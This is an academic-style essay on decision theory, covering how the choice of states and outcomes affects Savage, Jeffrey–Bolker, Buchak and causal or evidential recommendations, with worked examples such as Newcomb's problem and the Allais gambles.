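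Neither constant act is among the four. Adding actions or outcomes would not help, because the construction always produces states in which every action has the same outcome. Constant acts therefore conflict with detailed descriptions even in a table this small, although the conflict is hard to see in Savage's format, which doesn't specify what a state contains.

Schipper considers three responses and finds each unsatisfactory. We could delete s₁ and s₄, which makes every remaining act coherent, but this assumes the agent gives those states zero probability, which no choice has shown. We could allow incoherent acts, since people do sign contradictory contracts and end up in court, but it is hard to say what a preference for such a contract would reveal. Or we could keep only the coherent acts, but this leaves far fewer preferences from which to infer beliefs.

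In the last case, we can't infer anything about the probability of s₁ or s₄ from choices, because all acts have the same outcome in each of those states. An expected-utility maximiser can ignore such states, but some other decision-makers can't. Schipper imagines someone who is unsure which probabilities are right and judges each act by its lowest expected value. Act *a* pays $132 in the first state and $0 in the second, act *b* pays $36 and $60, and both lose $36 in a third state. The person considers two sets of probabilities, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). With all three states included, the lowest expected value is $24 for *a* and $20 for *b*, so the person chooses *a*. If we delete the third state and rescale the probabilities, the values become $44 for *a* and $48 for *b*, so the person chooses *b*.

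The choice of states can also determine whether an observer calls someone irrational. In Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. People typically prefer a $100 bet on red to one on green, but prefer a bet on "green or blue" to one on "red or blue". If the only states are the three colours, no probabilities fit both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than green and the second requires the opposite. Schipper adds a fourth state in which only the two preferred bets pay, as a participant might if they slightly distrusted the experimenter. If there are 30 balls of each colour and one extra ball for the new state, both preferences maximise expected value, since the bet on red is worth about $34 against $33 for green, and "green or blue" is worth about $67 against $66 for "red or blue".

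Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, reworks Savage's omelette example. The cook can inspect the egg in the bowl, inspect it in the saucer, or throw it away uninspected. Each inspection has two possible results. Throwing the egg away has only one, a five-egg omelette, because the cook never learns whether the discarded egg was good. That makes 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 states. The inspections agree in two of them, which are Savage's "good" and "rotten", and disagree in the other two, which can happen if inspection is fallible. Savage ruled out the states with disagreement when he drew his table, but Karni lets the cook decide whether they are possible.

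Karni builds grand and small worlds by the same method, and they differ only in which actions and outcomes they include. This gives "complete" a clear meaning, but only relative to a list of actions and outcomes, and to build a grand world we would still need to list every possible one. People also couldn't observe the true state in full. For example, a patient who has surgery at Johns Hopkins never finds out how the same operation would have gone at the Mayo Clinic.

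### Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Jeffrey's theory of propositions, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem, does not need a basic level of description. Any proposition the agent thinks possible can be split into ever finer ones, and its desirability is the same however we split it. A cook can judge how desirable "I have pizza or go hungry" is before considering how likely each is, and a consistent cook will rank it between having pizza and going hungry.

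The theory also does not require constant acts. The cook regards the proposition "The sixth egg is rotten and I make a good six-egg omelette with it" as impossible, so never has to rank it.

In exchange, preferences fix probabilities and desirabilities less tightly. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.5, and rain has a desirability of −1 and dry weather 1, so that the average is 0. We can choose a number c and replace the probability and desirability of every proposition A as follows:

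P′(A) = P(A) × [1 + c × Des(A)]

Des′(A) = Des(A) / [1 + c × Des(A)]

With c = 0.2, the results are:

| Proposition | P | Des | P′ | Des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.5 | −1 | 0.4 | −1.25 |
| It stays dry | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.83 |

The average is still 0, since 0.4 × (−1.25) + 0.6 × 0.83 is 0 apart from rounding. The new numbers rank every proposition in the same order as the old ones, so we cannot tell from the agent's preferences whether rain has probability 0.5 or 0.4. The rescaling works as long as the term in square brackets is positive for every proposition. It would fail for every c except 0 if desirabilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, but few people would accept unlimited desirabilities just to make their probabilities unique.

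Joyce closed this gap by adding a second kind of evidence, the agent's judgments about which propositions are more likely than others. If the agent judges rain and dry weather equally likely, that judgment rules out a probability of 0.4. Like Baccelli's proposal for state-dependent utility, this approach no longer recovers beliefs from preferences alone.

A second drawback is that agents must assign probabilities to their own acts, since Jeffrey treats acts as propositions. Savage's cook doesn't need to judge how likely it is that the egg will go into the bowl. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn objected that people can't treat an option as open while predicting whether they will take it. If someone offered the cook a bet on where the egg would go, the cook could settle the bet by choosing. People can predict their later choices, as Ulysses does when he has himself tied to the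 mast because of what he would otherwise do, but the objection still has some force for the choice an agent is making now.

A position called subjective naturalism turns this drawback into an argument for Jeffrey's framework. It starts from the idea that an agent is part of the physical world and obeys the same laws as everything else. On this view, a model of an agent should be rich, meaning it contains every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about the agent. It should also be austere, meaning it leaves out whatever the agent thinks is impossible. Savage's framework isn't rich, because it gives the agent no beliefs about its own acts, and it isn't austere, because it requires the agent to rank miracles.

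Jeffrey–Bolker theory does better on both counts, though it includes endlessly finer propositions, far more than any person considers. Even if one accepts the argument, including "I will break the egg" in the model does not explain what makes breaking the egg something the agent controls. Both requirements also concern only what the agent can already think of, so they give no guidance when the agent encounters something new.

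### When the description lacks a possibility

*How is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Under ambiguity, people know what might happen but not how likely it is, as with Ellsberg's urn. Under unawareness, their list of possibilities is incomplete. For example, the cook might tap the sixth egg and realise that it could be hard-boiled, a possibility for which neither Savage's table nor Karni's has a state.

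The economist George Shackle saw a difficulty here for any theory that uses probabilities. If someone has divided all their probability among five hypotheses and then thinks of a sixth, some of the five must lose probability to make room for it. In ordinary learning, the list of hypotheses stays fixed, and a hypothesis loses probability because of evidence against it.

In Karni's construction, discovering a new action refines the states. If Schipper's investor could also lease the firm, each of the four states would split in two, according to whether leasing paid $100 or nothing. Discovering a new outcome expands the set of states. If the firm might also pay $50, there would be 3² = 9 states, five of which were not in the original description.

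In 2013 Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for both cases, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When awareness grows, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. For any two old states s and t that the agent had not ruled out,

P_new(s) / P_new(t) = P_old(s) / P_old(t)

If a discovery has split the old states, the rule applies to the events that correspond to them. The rule gets its name because it adds possibilities, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning removes them. Both preserve the relative probabilities of the possibilities present both before and after the change.

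Briggs's cook thought the egg was good with probability 0.8 and rotten with probability 0.2, a ratio of four to one. If the cook now gives "hard-boiled" a probability of 0.05, the rule preserves that ratio by requiring 0.76 for good and 0.19 for rotten, but it does not determine the 0.05. Karni and Vierø derived the rule from axioms about preference, including one that keeps the agent's ranking of two acts unchanged if the acts differ only in the old states. That seems right for the egg, since the cook learns nothing about whether it is fresh by realizing that it might be boiled.

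The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that the rule fails when a new possibility is relevant to the old ones. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests a possibility you had not thought of, that they are planning your surprise party. This makes an affair seem less likely relative to friendship.

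Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that before that evening you gave an affair a probability of 0.1 and friendship 0.9. You thought the lie and the visit had a 0.5 chance of happening if there was an affair and a 0.01 chance if there was only friendship. After you see your partner, the probability of an affair rises to about 85%, since 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and 0.05 is about 85% of their sum. Once you realise that friends plan parties, you might raise the 0.01 to 0.06, and the probability of an affair falls to about 48%.

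A defender of reverse Bayesianism could answer that the rule applies to the probabilities people had before they saw any relevant evidence. The ratio of 0.1 to 0.9 did stay fixed in this calculation, and only the strength of the evidence changed. This answer saves the rule, but to apply it, people would have to reconstruct those earlier probabilities.

Steele and Stefánsson's other example makes that harder. You wonder whether a cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, and whether the film is in French or German. Then it occurs to you that the difficulty of the language also matters, because you speak neither language well. You suspect that the owner prefers films with simple language, which you associate with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before. Merely refining the possibilities has changed the ratio between the probabilities of a thriller and a comedy, although no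 new event has occurred. A defender of the rule would have to treat everything you know about the owner as evidence and go back to a time before you knew it. The rule looks safest when the new possibility is irrelevant to comparing the old ones, as in the egg example, but the agent has to judge whether it is.

People can also expect to discover outcomes that they cannot yet describe, and prepare for them. Karni and Vierø's later work models such agents with an enlarged set of conceivable states. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, rejects any such universal set. His decision trees may grow in ways that no single model could describe in advance. He doubts that even the theorist has a complete description to compare with the agent's.

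He recommends that agents cut the tree off where they can no longer analyse it and give each cut end a numerical estimate of how good things will eventually turn out to be. They should choose the act with the highest expected value in the shortened tree, discard the branches they have left behind, and add detail to what remains before choosing again. Chess programs do something similar when they search a limited number of continuations and estimate the value of positions they cannot play out to the end.

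Enriching the tree can be worthwhile even before the first choice. In one of Hammond's examples, an agency is deciding whether to deepen a village well. Its first analysis covers drilling costs and the effect on local prices. The agency then realises that a deeper well might lower the water table under neighbouring villages, so it must also decide whether to pay for a groundwater survey.

Hammond's numbers have the same role as Savage's small-world utilities, since each stands for a future that the agent has not described. Savage could define the correct utility as an average over the grand world. Hammond appeals instead to the value that the decision will turn out to have in hindsight, which never requires a complete description. But the procedure doesn't guarantee a good estimate. If the agency had never thought of the water table, it could have made no errors in its calculations and still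 drained its neighbours' wells. Huttegger (2017), in *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds*, reaches a similar conclusion about learning. A person can apply Bayesian methods to whatever information they have, but success by that measure doesn't show that their learning is rational in a larger context.

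## Which ways of dividing up the states are legitimate?

Nobody can write down a complete description, so agents have to use partial ones, some of which are worse than others. One way to find a bad description is to divide up the states differently, without changing anything the agent cares about, and check whether the recommended act changes. If it does, either the decision rule or one of the descriptions is flawed.

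### Splitting a state in two

Suppose an agent has no idea which of two states obtains. A risky act pays 10 units of utility in the first state and 0 in the second, while a safe act pays 4 in both. Under the Laplace rule, the agent treats the states as equally likely and maximises expected utility. The risky act has an expected utility of 5, so the agent chooses it over the safe one.

We can also split the second state by whether it is raining in Lima. The risky act yields 0 either way, so the split adds nothing relevant. But there are now three states with a probability of 1/3 each, so the risky act's score falls to 10/3, or about 3.33, and the safe act now scores higher.

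An agent with fixed probabilities does not have this problem. If the second state has a probability of 0.5, the probabilities of its two parts must add up to 0.5, as 0.1 and 0.4 do. An act that yields u in both parts then gets 0.1u + 0.4u = 0.5u from them, as before, and the risky act still scores 5. The Laplace rule goes wrong because its probabilities depend on the number of states.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, uses the term "state-individuation invariance" for the requirement that splitting a state into duplicates should never change a preference between two acts. The economist Ken Binmore considers this requirement indispensable and rejects the Laplace rule for violating it. Gustafsson replies that this objection would rule out every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities, since, as he proves using only three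 acts, they all violate the requirement.

| Act | S₁ | S₂, first half | S₂, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before S₂ is split, act *a* pays 2 in S₁ and 1 in S₂, and *b* pays 1 in S₁ and 2 in S₂. The agent has no reason to think either state more probable, so it should be indifferent between *a* and *b*. If splitting S₂ makes no difference, the agent is still indifferent afterwards. *b* and *c* differ only in that the payoffs in S₁ and the second half of S₂ are swapped, so the agent should be indifferent between them too. Assuming that indifference is transitive, and that adding a third option never changes a preference between two others, the agent must also be indifferent between *a* and *c*. But *c* is at least as good as *a* in every state and better in one, so the agent should prefer *c*.

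Every rule must therefore give something up. The maximin rule, which judges an act by its worst outcome, passes the splitting test by ranking *a* and *c* equally, even though *c* is better than *a* in some state and worse in none. The leximin rule breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes. It correctly ranks *c* above *a*, but it fails the splitting test because it ranks *a* and *b* equally when there are two states and ranks *b* higher when there are three.

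A defender of Binmore could object that the proof treats S₁ as interchangeable with the whole of S₂ and then with half of it. No agent who gave all three cells a positive probability could accept both. That is true, but an agent with no probabilities has no grounds for accepting one and refusing the other, and the main rivals of the Laplace rule accept both. (The power-seeking theorems about AI agents rely on a related kind of equal treatment, applied to outcomes.)

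Gustafsson does not claim to have rescued the Laplace rule. A ranking that depends on an arbitrary division is still arbitrary, even if all the rival rankings are too. To make the division less arbitrary, he considers a principle that distinguishes two states only if some possible act has different outcomes in them. But someone could offer a bet on the rain in Lima, or on almost anything else, so this principle would probably create an enormous number of states. Considering only the available acts would keep the number down, but then adding an option could change the states, and therefore the agent's preference between the old options. The safer conclusion is that agents should not get their probabilities by counting states.

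### Treating a gamble as a single outcome

If the probabilities are fixed, an option's expected utility doesn't depend on how the states are divided, but this isn't true of every decision rule. Buchak's risk-weighted theory is an exception. The cautious agent from before squares the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Let X be an even chance of 0 or 2, which this agent values at (1/2)² × 2 = 0.5. Suppose we offer the agent an even chance of getting X or 0.6.

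| Description | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| X entered as one outcome worth 0.5 | 0.5 + (1/2)² × 0.1 | 0.525 |
| 0, 0.6 and 2 entered separately | (3/4)² × 0.6 + (1/4)² × 1.4 | 0.425 |

If the alternative is a sure 0.5, the agent should take the gamble under the first description and refuse it under the second. An expected-utility maximiser would value X at 1 and the gamble at 0.8 under both descriptions.

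The two values differ because an outcome's weight in Buchak's theory depends on its rank among all the outcomes. One result of X is below 0.6 and the other is above it, but this ranking is lost when X is entered as one number. X's contribution therefore depends on the rest of the gamble. On its own, X is worth 0.5. In the gamble with 0.6, X would have to be entered as about 0.37 to give the right total, and if we replace 0.6 with 3, it would have to be entered as about 0.83.

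Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, accepts all this. Her theory covers only final outcomes, and X is a gamble, so the figure of 0.525 is a mistake. Her agent needs to know more facts before choosing than an expected-utility maximiser does, but she regards this as a merit, because those are the facts that ultimately matter.

The philosopher Briggs objected that such an agent loses a valuable way of simplifying decisions. In one example, a frozen yogurt may be cursed and may come with a free topping. An expected-utility maximiser can reduce the decision to two states, "cursed" and "not cursed", by averaging within each. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that her agent can often simplify too, provided that the merged outcomes are neighbours in the ranking. Every cursed outcome in the example is worse than every uncursed one, so the agent can evaluate the two groups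 separately. It could not do the same with "topping" and "no topping", because those outcomes overlap in value. X and a prize of 3 can also be evaluated separately, and the figure of 0.83 stays the same if the prize rises to 4.

This rule for merging states is workable, but an agent has to know roughly how the hidden outcomes compare before using it. Someone who hasn't thought about what X contains can't tell whether its results lie on both sides of 0.6.

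Thoma and Weisberg object that Buchak's theory fails to justify the common preference for a sure million dollars once the million is treated as a gamble over possible lives. Buchak replies that the symmetrical bell curves they use for these gambles misrepresent the effect of money. A million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely, she argues, so its curve should have a high peak and a long tail of bad outcomes. With curves of this shape and a lower utility for $5 million, her rule again favours the sure million. But the standard deviation of her curves is about 0.106, which is close to the 0.1 that Thoma and Weisberg called implausibly small and well below the 0.2 they assumed. Buchak gives the width as 0.17, but that is a scale parameter, which is larger than the standard deviation when a curve is skewed.

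Buchak's other answer is more persuasive. People who consider this choice as a thought experiment accept its terms, so they treat the million as a final outcome. They reason that a guaranteed good result is worth protecting, and her theory explains why that reasoning is coherent. This defends the reasoning in an idealised case, but in real decisions a prize almost always leads to further risks, and Buchak agrees that people should then consider those risks. She also accepts that, under plausible assumptions, her theory and expected utility recommend much the same acts in the grand world. Thoma and Weisberg conclude that a person with limited time would do better to maximise expected utility in a small table.

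### States that depend on the act

So far, the agent's choice has had no bearing on which state obtains. When it does, even a simple table can mislead. Richard Jeffrey's example is a country deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will do the same. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives these utilities:

| Act | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
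| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is better by 50 whether there is war or peace, so it dominates arming. If the choice doesn't affect the chance of war, the country can disarm without asking how likely war is. But someone who believes in deterrence thinks the choice does affect it. Suppose the chance of war is 0.1 if the country arms and 0.8 if it disarms. Then arming is better, because its expected utility is 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10, while that of disarming is 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30.

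The dominance argument compares arming with disarming *in the same state*, so it leaves out the chance that disarming will lead to a different state. Savage's theory avoids this error by requiring states that are independent of the acts. We can meet this requirement if each state specifies how the rival would respond to either choice, much as Karni's states specify what each action would lead to. The probabilities below are invented, but they agree with the deterrence theorist's.

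| Act | War either way (0.1) | War only if we disarm (0.7) | Peace either way (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Disarm | −50 | −50 | 50 | −30 |

Disarming no longer dominates, because it is worse in the middle column. Someone who gives that column a probability of zero doesn't believe in deterrence, and for this person the original argument is sound.

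Jeffrey worried that agents might not always be able to find independent states. With his own formula, they can keep "war" and "peace" as the states and weight each outcome by the probability of the state given the act. Finding independent states and using Jeffrey's formula both work here, since arming is correlated with peace only because it helps to keep the peace. The two methods can recommend different acts when an act is evidence for a state that it cannot influence.

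### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the closed box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose that the agent is 99% confident that the prediction is correct, whichever choice they make, and that each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

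One natural choice of states is what the predictor expected:

| Act | Expected one box | Expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column, so it dominates. But we can also divide the possibilities by whether the prediction is right:

| Act | Right (0.99) | Wrong (0.01) | Expected utility |
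|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | 990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | 11,000 |

In this table neither act dominates, and taking one box is far better on average. Both tables are accurate and list the same four outcomes.

Each table satisfies one requirement of independence and violates another. The accuracy of the prediction is *probabilistically* independent of the act, since the prediction is 99% likely to be right either way. It is not *causally* independent, because the prediction is already fixed and the agent's choice makes it right or wrong. The predictor's expectation is causally independent of the act, because the agent can no longer influence it, but not probabilistically independent, because choosing one box is strong evidence that the predictor expected one box. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses this difference to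 define the two main schools. Evidential decision theory requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, so it recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory requires causally independent states, so it recommends taking both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* argues that dominance settles Newcomb's problem if it applies in any accurate table. This claim needs a restriction, because the table of war and peace was also accurate and dominance gave the wrong answer there. The argument for taking two boxes therefore also needs the premise that dominance reasoning is valid whenever the states are causally independent of the acts, which is the point in dispute.

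A thought experiment supports that premise. A friend can see inside the closed box and wants you to get as much money as possible. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend will advise you to take both. Since you know what a better-informed friend would say, it seems perverse to do the opposite. Supporters of taking one box point out that people who do so nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Causal theorists answer that the first group had a better choice, between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and that each of them could have had another $1,000. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31.4% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 21.3% towards taking one.

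Less fanciful cases have the same structure. Tobacco companies once suggested that smoking did not cause cancer, and that a gene caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose someone believes this false story and thinks the chance of cancer is 0.8 given that they smoke and 0.2 given that they don't. They assign smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10. Under Jeffrey's formula, smoking has a value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and not smoking has a value of 0.2 × (−10) = −2. Not smoking has the higher value, so someone who follows the formula would give up a pleasure they believe to be harmless.

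Some evidential theorists reply that a person with such a gene would notice the desire to smoke, and that once they know about the desire, smoking gives them no more evidence about the gene. Similarly, agents in Newcomb's problem who know the beliefs and desires the predictor relied on may learn nothing more about the prediction from their choice. The prediction is then independent of the act in both senses, and both theories recommend taking two boxes. This defence fails for agents who do not know their own motives well enough. Jeffrey tried several ways of making his theory recommend both boxes, and finally decided that the agent in Newcomb's problem does not face a genuine decision.

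### States that the agent cannot influence

Causal theorists need a general rule that admits "the predictor expected one box" and excludes "the prediction is right". The philosopher Brian Skyrms separated the factors that the agent's act may influence from those that it may not. Each K is a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence, and each C is a specification of factors within it. The value of an act A is

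Value(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K and A) × u(C and K and A)]

The inner sum runs over the Cs and gives the act's expected utility if a particular K is true. The outer sum averages these results over the Ks. The probability of K is not conditional on the act, so any evidence the act provides about things the agent cannot change does not affect the act's expected utility.

In the smoking story, the gene is a K and cancer is a C. Suppose for simplicity that everyone with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does, and that the gene has probability g. Smoking has a value of 1 − 10g and not smoking has a value of −10g, so smoking is better by 1 whatever g is. If smoking causes cancer, the Ks must allow for that, and the advantage can disappear.

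David Lewis proposed a closely related rule, in which the states are dependency hypotheses. Each hypothesis specifies as fully as possible how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on what the agent does now. "War only if we disarm" is a simple example. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that the closed box contains a million whatever the agent does, and the other is that it is empty whatever the agent does. If the first has probability q, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000.

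Lewis also showed why his formula, which multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of the act in that state, needs such a restriction. If each state specifies exactly how much utility the agent will end up with, then every act has the same utility within a given state, and so the same expected utility. Studying for an exam would rank no higher than ignoring it, because the states already include the effects of studying.

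### Formulas that work with any states

Restricting the choice of states burdens agents with identifying suitable ones before they can calculate anything. Jeffrey's theory needs no such restriction, because it gives a proposition the same value however we split it, a property called partition invariance. We can check this in Newcomb's problem using Jeffrey's conditional probabilities in the first table. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. These are the same values we got from the states "right" and "wrong".

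Joyce considered this a major advantage over Savage's theory because, as Thoma explains, it justifies using small worlds, provided the agent values coarse outcomes correctly. Briggs's cook, who had not thought of pizza, did not meet that condition.

Causal theorists can have the same advantage if they change the probabilities. One version of their theory uses the probability that a state *would* obtain if the agent performed the act. Let q be the probability that the predictor expected the agent to take one box. The prediction would then be right with probability q if the agent took one box, and with probability 1 − q if the agent took both. With these probabilities, the value of taking both boxes in the second Newcomb table is (1 − q) × 1,000 + q × 1,001,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000, which agrees with Lewis's result. From the causal point of view, the mistake in the original calculation was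 to use 0.99 for both acts.

Joyce's causal theory achieves this for every partition with a method Lewis called imaging. Ordinary conditional probability discards every possible world in which the agent does not perform the act and rescales the rest. Imaging instead moves the probability of each discarded world to the most similar world in which the agent does perform it. Suppose the agent initially thinks she is equally likely to make either choice. The table shows what happens when she considers taking both boxes.

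| Possible world | Initial probability | Conditional on taking both | Imaged on taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one, predictor expected one | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes one, predictor expected both | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes both, predictor expected one | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Takes both, predictor expected both | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Imaging moves the 0.495 in the first row to the third row, because those worlds have the same prediction and the same money in the closed box. Taking both boxes is then worth 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000. The same procedure for taking one box gives 500,000. Joyce also uses the imaged probabilities to calculate the utility of the act within each state. Writing Pᴬ for the probabilities after imaging on act A, S for a state and W for a possible world, his theory gives

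EU(A) = Σ Pᴬ(S) × [Σ Pᴬ(W | S) × u(W)]

The total is the average utility of the worlds, weighted by their imaged probabilities, however we group the worlds into states. The agent can therefore use "right" and "wrong" as states.

A contributor to the forum thread *Decision theory and partition dependence* doubts that this achieves much. They argue that to work out what would happen if the agent acted differently, we must already know which facts the act leaves unchanged, and that knowing this amounts to having chosen a partition. On this view, there is "just a cosmetic difference" between the restricted and the invariant theories.

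The table above shows how much depends on that prior choice. We assumed that the most similar world is one with the same prediction. If we had instead chosen the world where the prediction is equally accurate, the 0.495 in the first row would move to the fourth row, and the 0.005 in the second row would move to the third. Taking both boxes would be worth 11,000 again, and taking one would be worth 990,000. Causal theorists rule out this choice because it changes the past, which they hold fixed when they ask what an act would bring about.

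Partition invariance cannot replace a judgment about what the agent can influence, but it lets someone who has made that judgment calculate with whichever states are convenient. Two people who disagree about what the agent can influence may use the same table and apply the same formula correctly, yet choose different acts.

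## How finely should outcomes be distinguished?

People may agree about the states and about what the agent can influence but still disagree about whether two outcomes are the same. This matters because axioms such as transitivity restrict preferences only when the same outcome appears in more than one choice.

The philosopher John Broome illustrated the problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with a man called Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity and could cost him money. Suppose Maurice has a trip to Rome booked and will pay a dollar to swap any option for one he prefers. He pays to swap Rome for home, again to swap home for mountaineering, and a third time to swap mountaineering for Rome. He ends up with the trip he started with and $3 less. Philosophers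 call such a series of trades a money pump.

Maurice has a reply, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, examines in detail. If he stays home when he could have gone mountaineering, he looks like a coward. If the alternative was Rome, he doesn't. "Home" therefore covers two outcomes, and he ranks the four outcomes like this:

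home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

This ranking contains no cycle. Maurice can also explain why he paid the $3 by saying that the offer of mountaineering turned a comfortable stay at home into a cowardly one, which he wanted to avoid.

Some redescriptions of this kind seem justified. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest chooses between two pieces of fruit, and the host gets the other. The guest would take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but would politely take the small apple over the big one. Few people would call this guest irrational. Taking the big apple and leaving the host a small one is a different outcome from taking it and leaving the host an orange.

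### The Allais gambles

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to expected utility, and one can reply to it in the same way. In one version, a lottery draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random. A person first chooses between A and B, and then, as a separate problem, between C and D.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
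| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the sure million over B, as in Thoma and Weisberg's example, but choose D over C, because an 11% chance is hardly better than a 10% chance and D's prize is much larger. No utilities for the three prizes fit both choices. If A is better than B, subtracting the 89 tickets on which they agree gives

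0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0)

If D is better than C, the same subtraction gives the opposite inequality. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two acts should not depend on states where they have the same outcome. Savage himself made the popular choices when he met a version of this problem. He then listed the gambles by ticket, as above, and decided that he had made a mistake.

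Allais did not think it was a mistake. Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox* that Allais intended a normative argument about "the rational man" and was not merely reporting what people do.

A defender of expected utility can agree with Allais about the choices and keep the theory. Someone who draws ticket 1 gets nothing after choosing either B or D, but only the person who chose B passed up a sure million. If getting nothing after B and getting nothing after D are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the two inequalities no longer conflict.

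If $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of 1.5, then D has an expected utility of 0.15 and C has 0.11, so D is preferred, as desired. If r is the utility of having nothing after refusing the million, B has an expected utility of 0.15 + 0.89 + 0.01r, which is below A's utility of 1 only if r is below −4. The regret would have to lower utility by more than four times as much as gaining $1 million raises it. The regret can be smaller if $5 million has a lower utility. At 1.2, for example, r only has to be below −1.

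The new outcome has to include the fact that the person gave up a *certainty*. If it meant only "nothing, on a ticket that would have won a million under the other option", ticket 1 would produce it in D as well as in B, because C pays a million on that ticket, and the contradiction would return. The outcome therefore includes a fact about the whole set of options, not just about how the draw turned out.

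### Why refining needs a limit

*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) describes redescription as a strategy for defending threatened axioms. But redescription can protect the axioms from any counterexample. Suppose someone chooses between each pair of three options, and we label each option with its alternative, such as "a when the other option is b". The three options become six outcomes, and each outcome appears in only one choice. If we give every chosen outcome a utility of 1 and every rejected one a utility of 0, the person has maximised utility each time, whatever they chose. Even people whose choices change when a doctor speaks of deaths instead of survivors could escape criticism in this way.

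In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) argues that the question of how finely to distinguish outcomes creates a dilemma for moderate Humeans, who hold a popular view of rationality. David Hume held that it is not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans agree that no single preference is irrational, but they require a person's preferences to be consistent with each other. This requirement rules nothing out if people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like. Any limit needs a principle that determines which differences count, and that principle will imply that some particular preferences are irrational, which a Humean can't accept.

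Mamou argues that Jeffrey's theory doesn't solve this problem, even though it gives a proposition the same desirability however we split it. Suppose "home without cowardice" has a desirability of 3, Rome 2, mountaineering 1 and "home with cowardice" 0. If Maurice thinks the two kinds of staying home equally likely, plain "home" has a desirability of 1.5, which puts it between Rome and mountaineering. But whenever someone offers him a choice, he knows what the alternative is, so he evaluates one of the finer propositions. The theory keeps his values for "home" and its two parts consistent, but it doesn't determine whether he was right to value the parts differently.

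### What could set the limit?

Broome suggests two remedies. The first treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows any distinction but requires indifference between outcomes that do not differ in such a way. Both remedies have the same result for Maurice. If avoiding the appearance of cowardice is a good reason for a preference, his choices are consistent. If it isn't, he must either count the two ways of staying home as one outcome or be indifferent between them, and his preferences again form a cycle.

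This remedy deals well with frivolous distinctions. Someone whose preferences form a cycle can't make them consistent by claiming to care whether the rejected option began with the letter R. But the remedy requires an independent account of good reasons, and people who disagree about those will disagree about who is consistent. In the Allais case, the verdict depends entirely on whether it is reasonable to dread regret, which is close to what Allais and his critics were already arguing about.

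The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed instead that two outcomes differ only if they differ in some property that the agent cares about. He thought people want things for their properties. Someone may want to go to the cinema because the film is good and also not want to go because it would disappoint his mother. The rule would have no force if "caring" just meant having a preference between the outcomes, because every odd preference would then justify its own distinction. We would therefore need to learn what Maurice cares about in the way we ordinarily learn about other people's motives, and decision theory would depend on everyday psychology.

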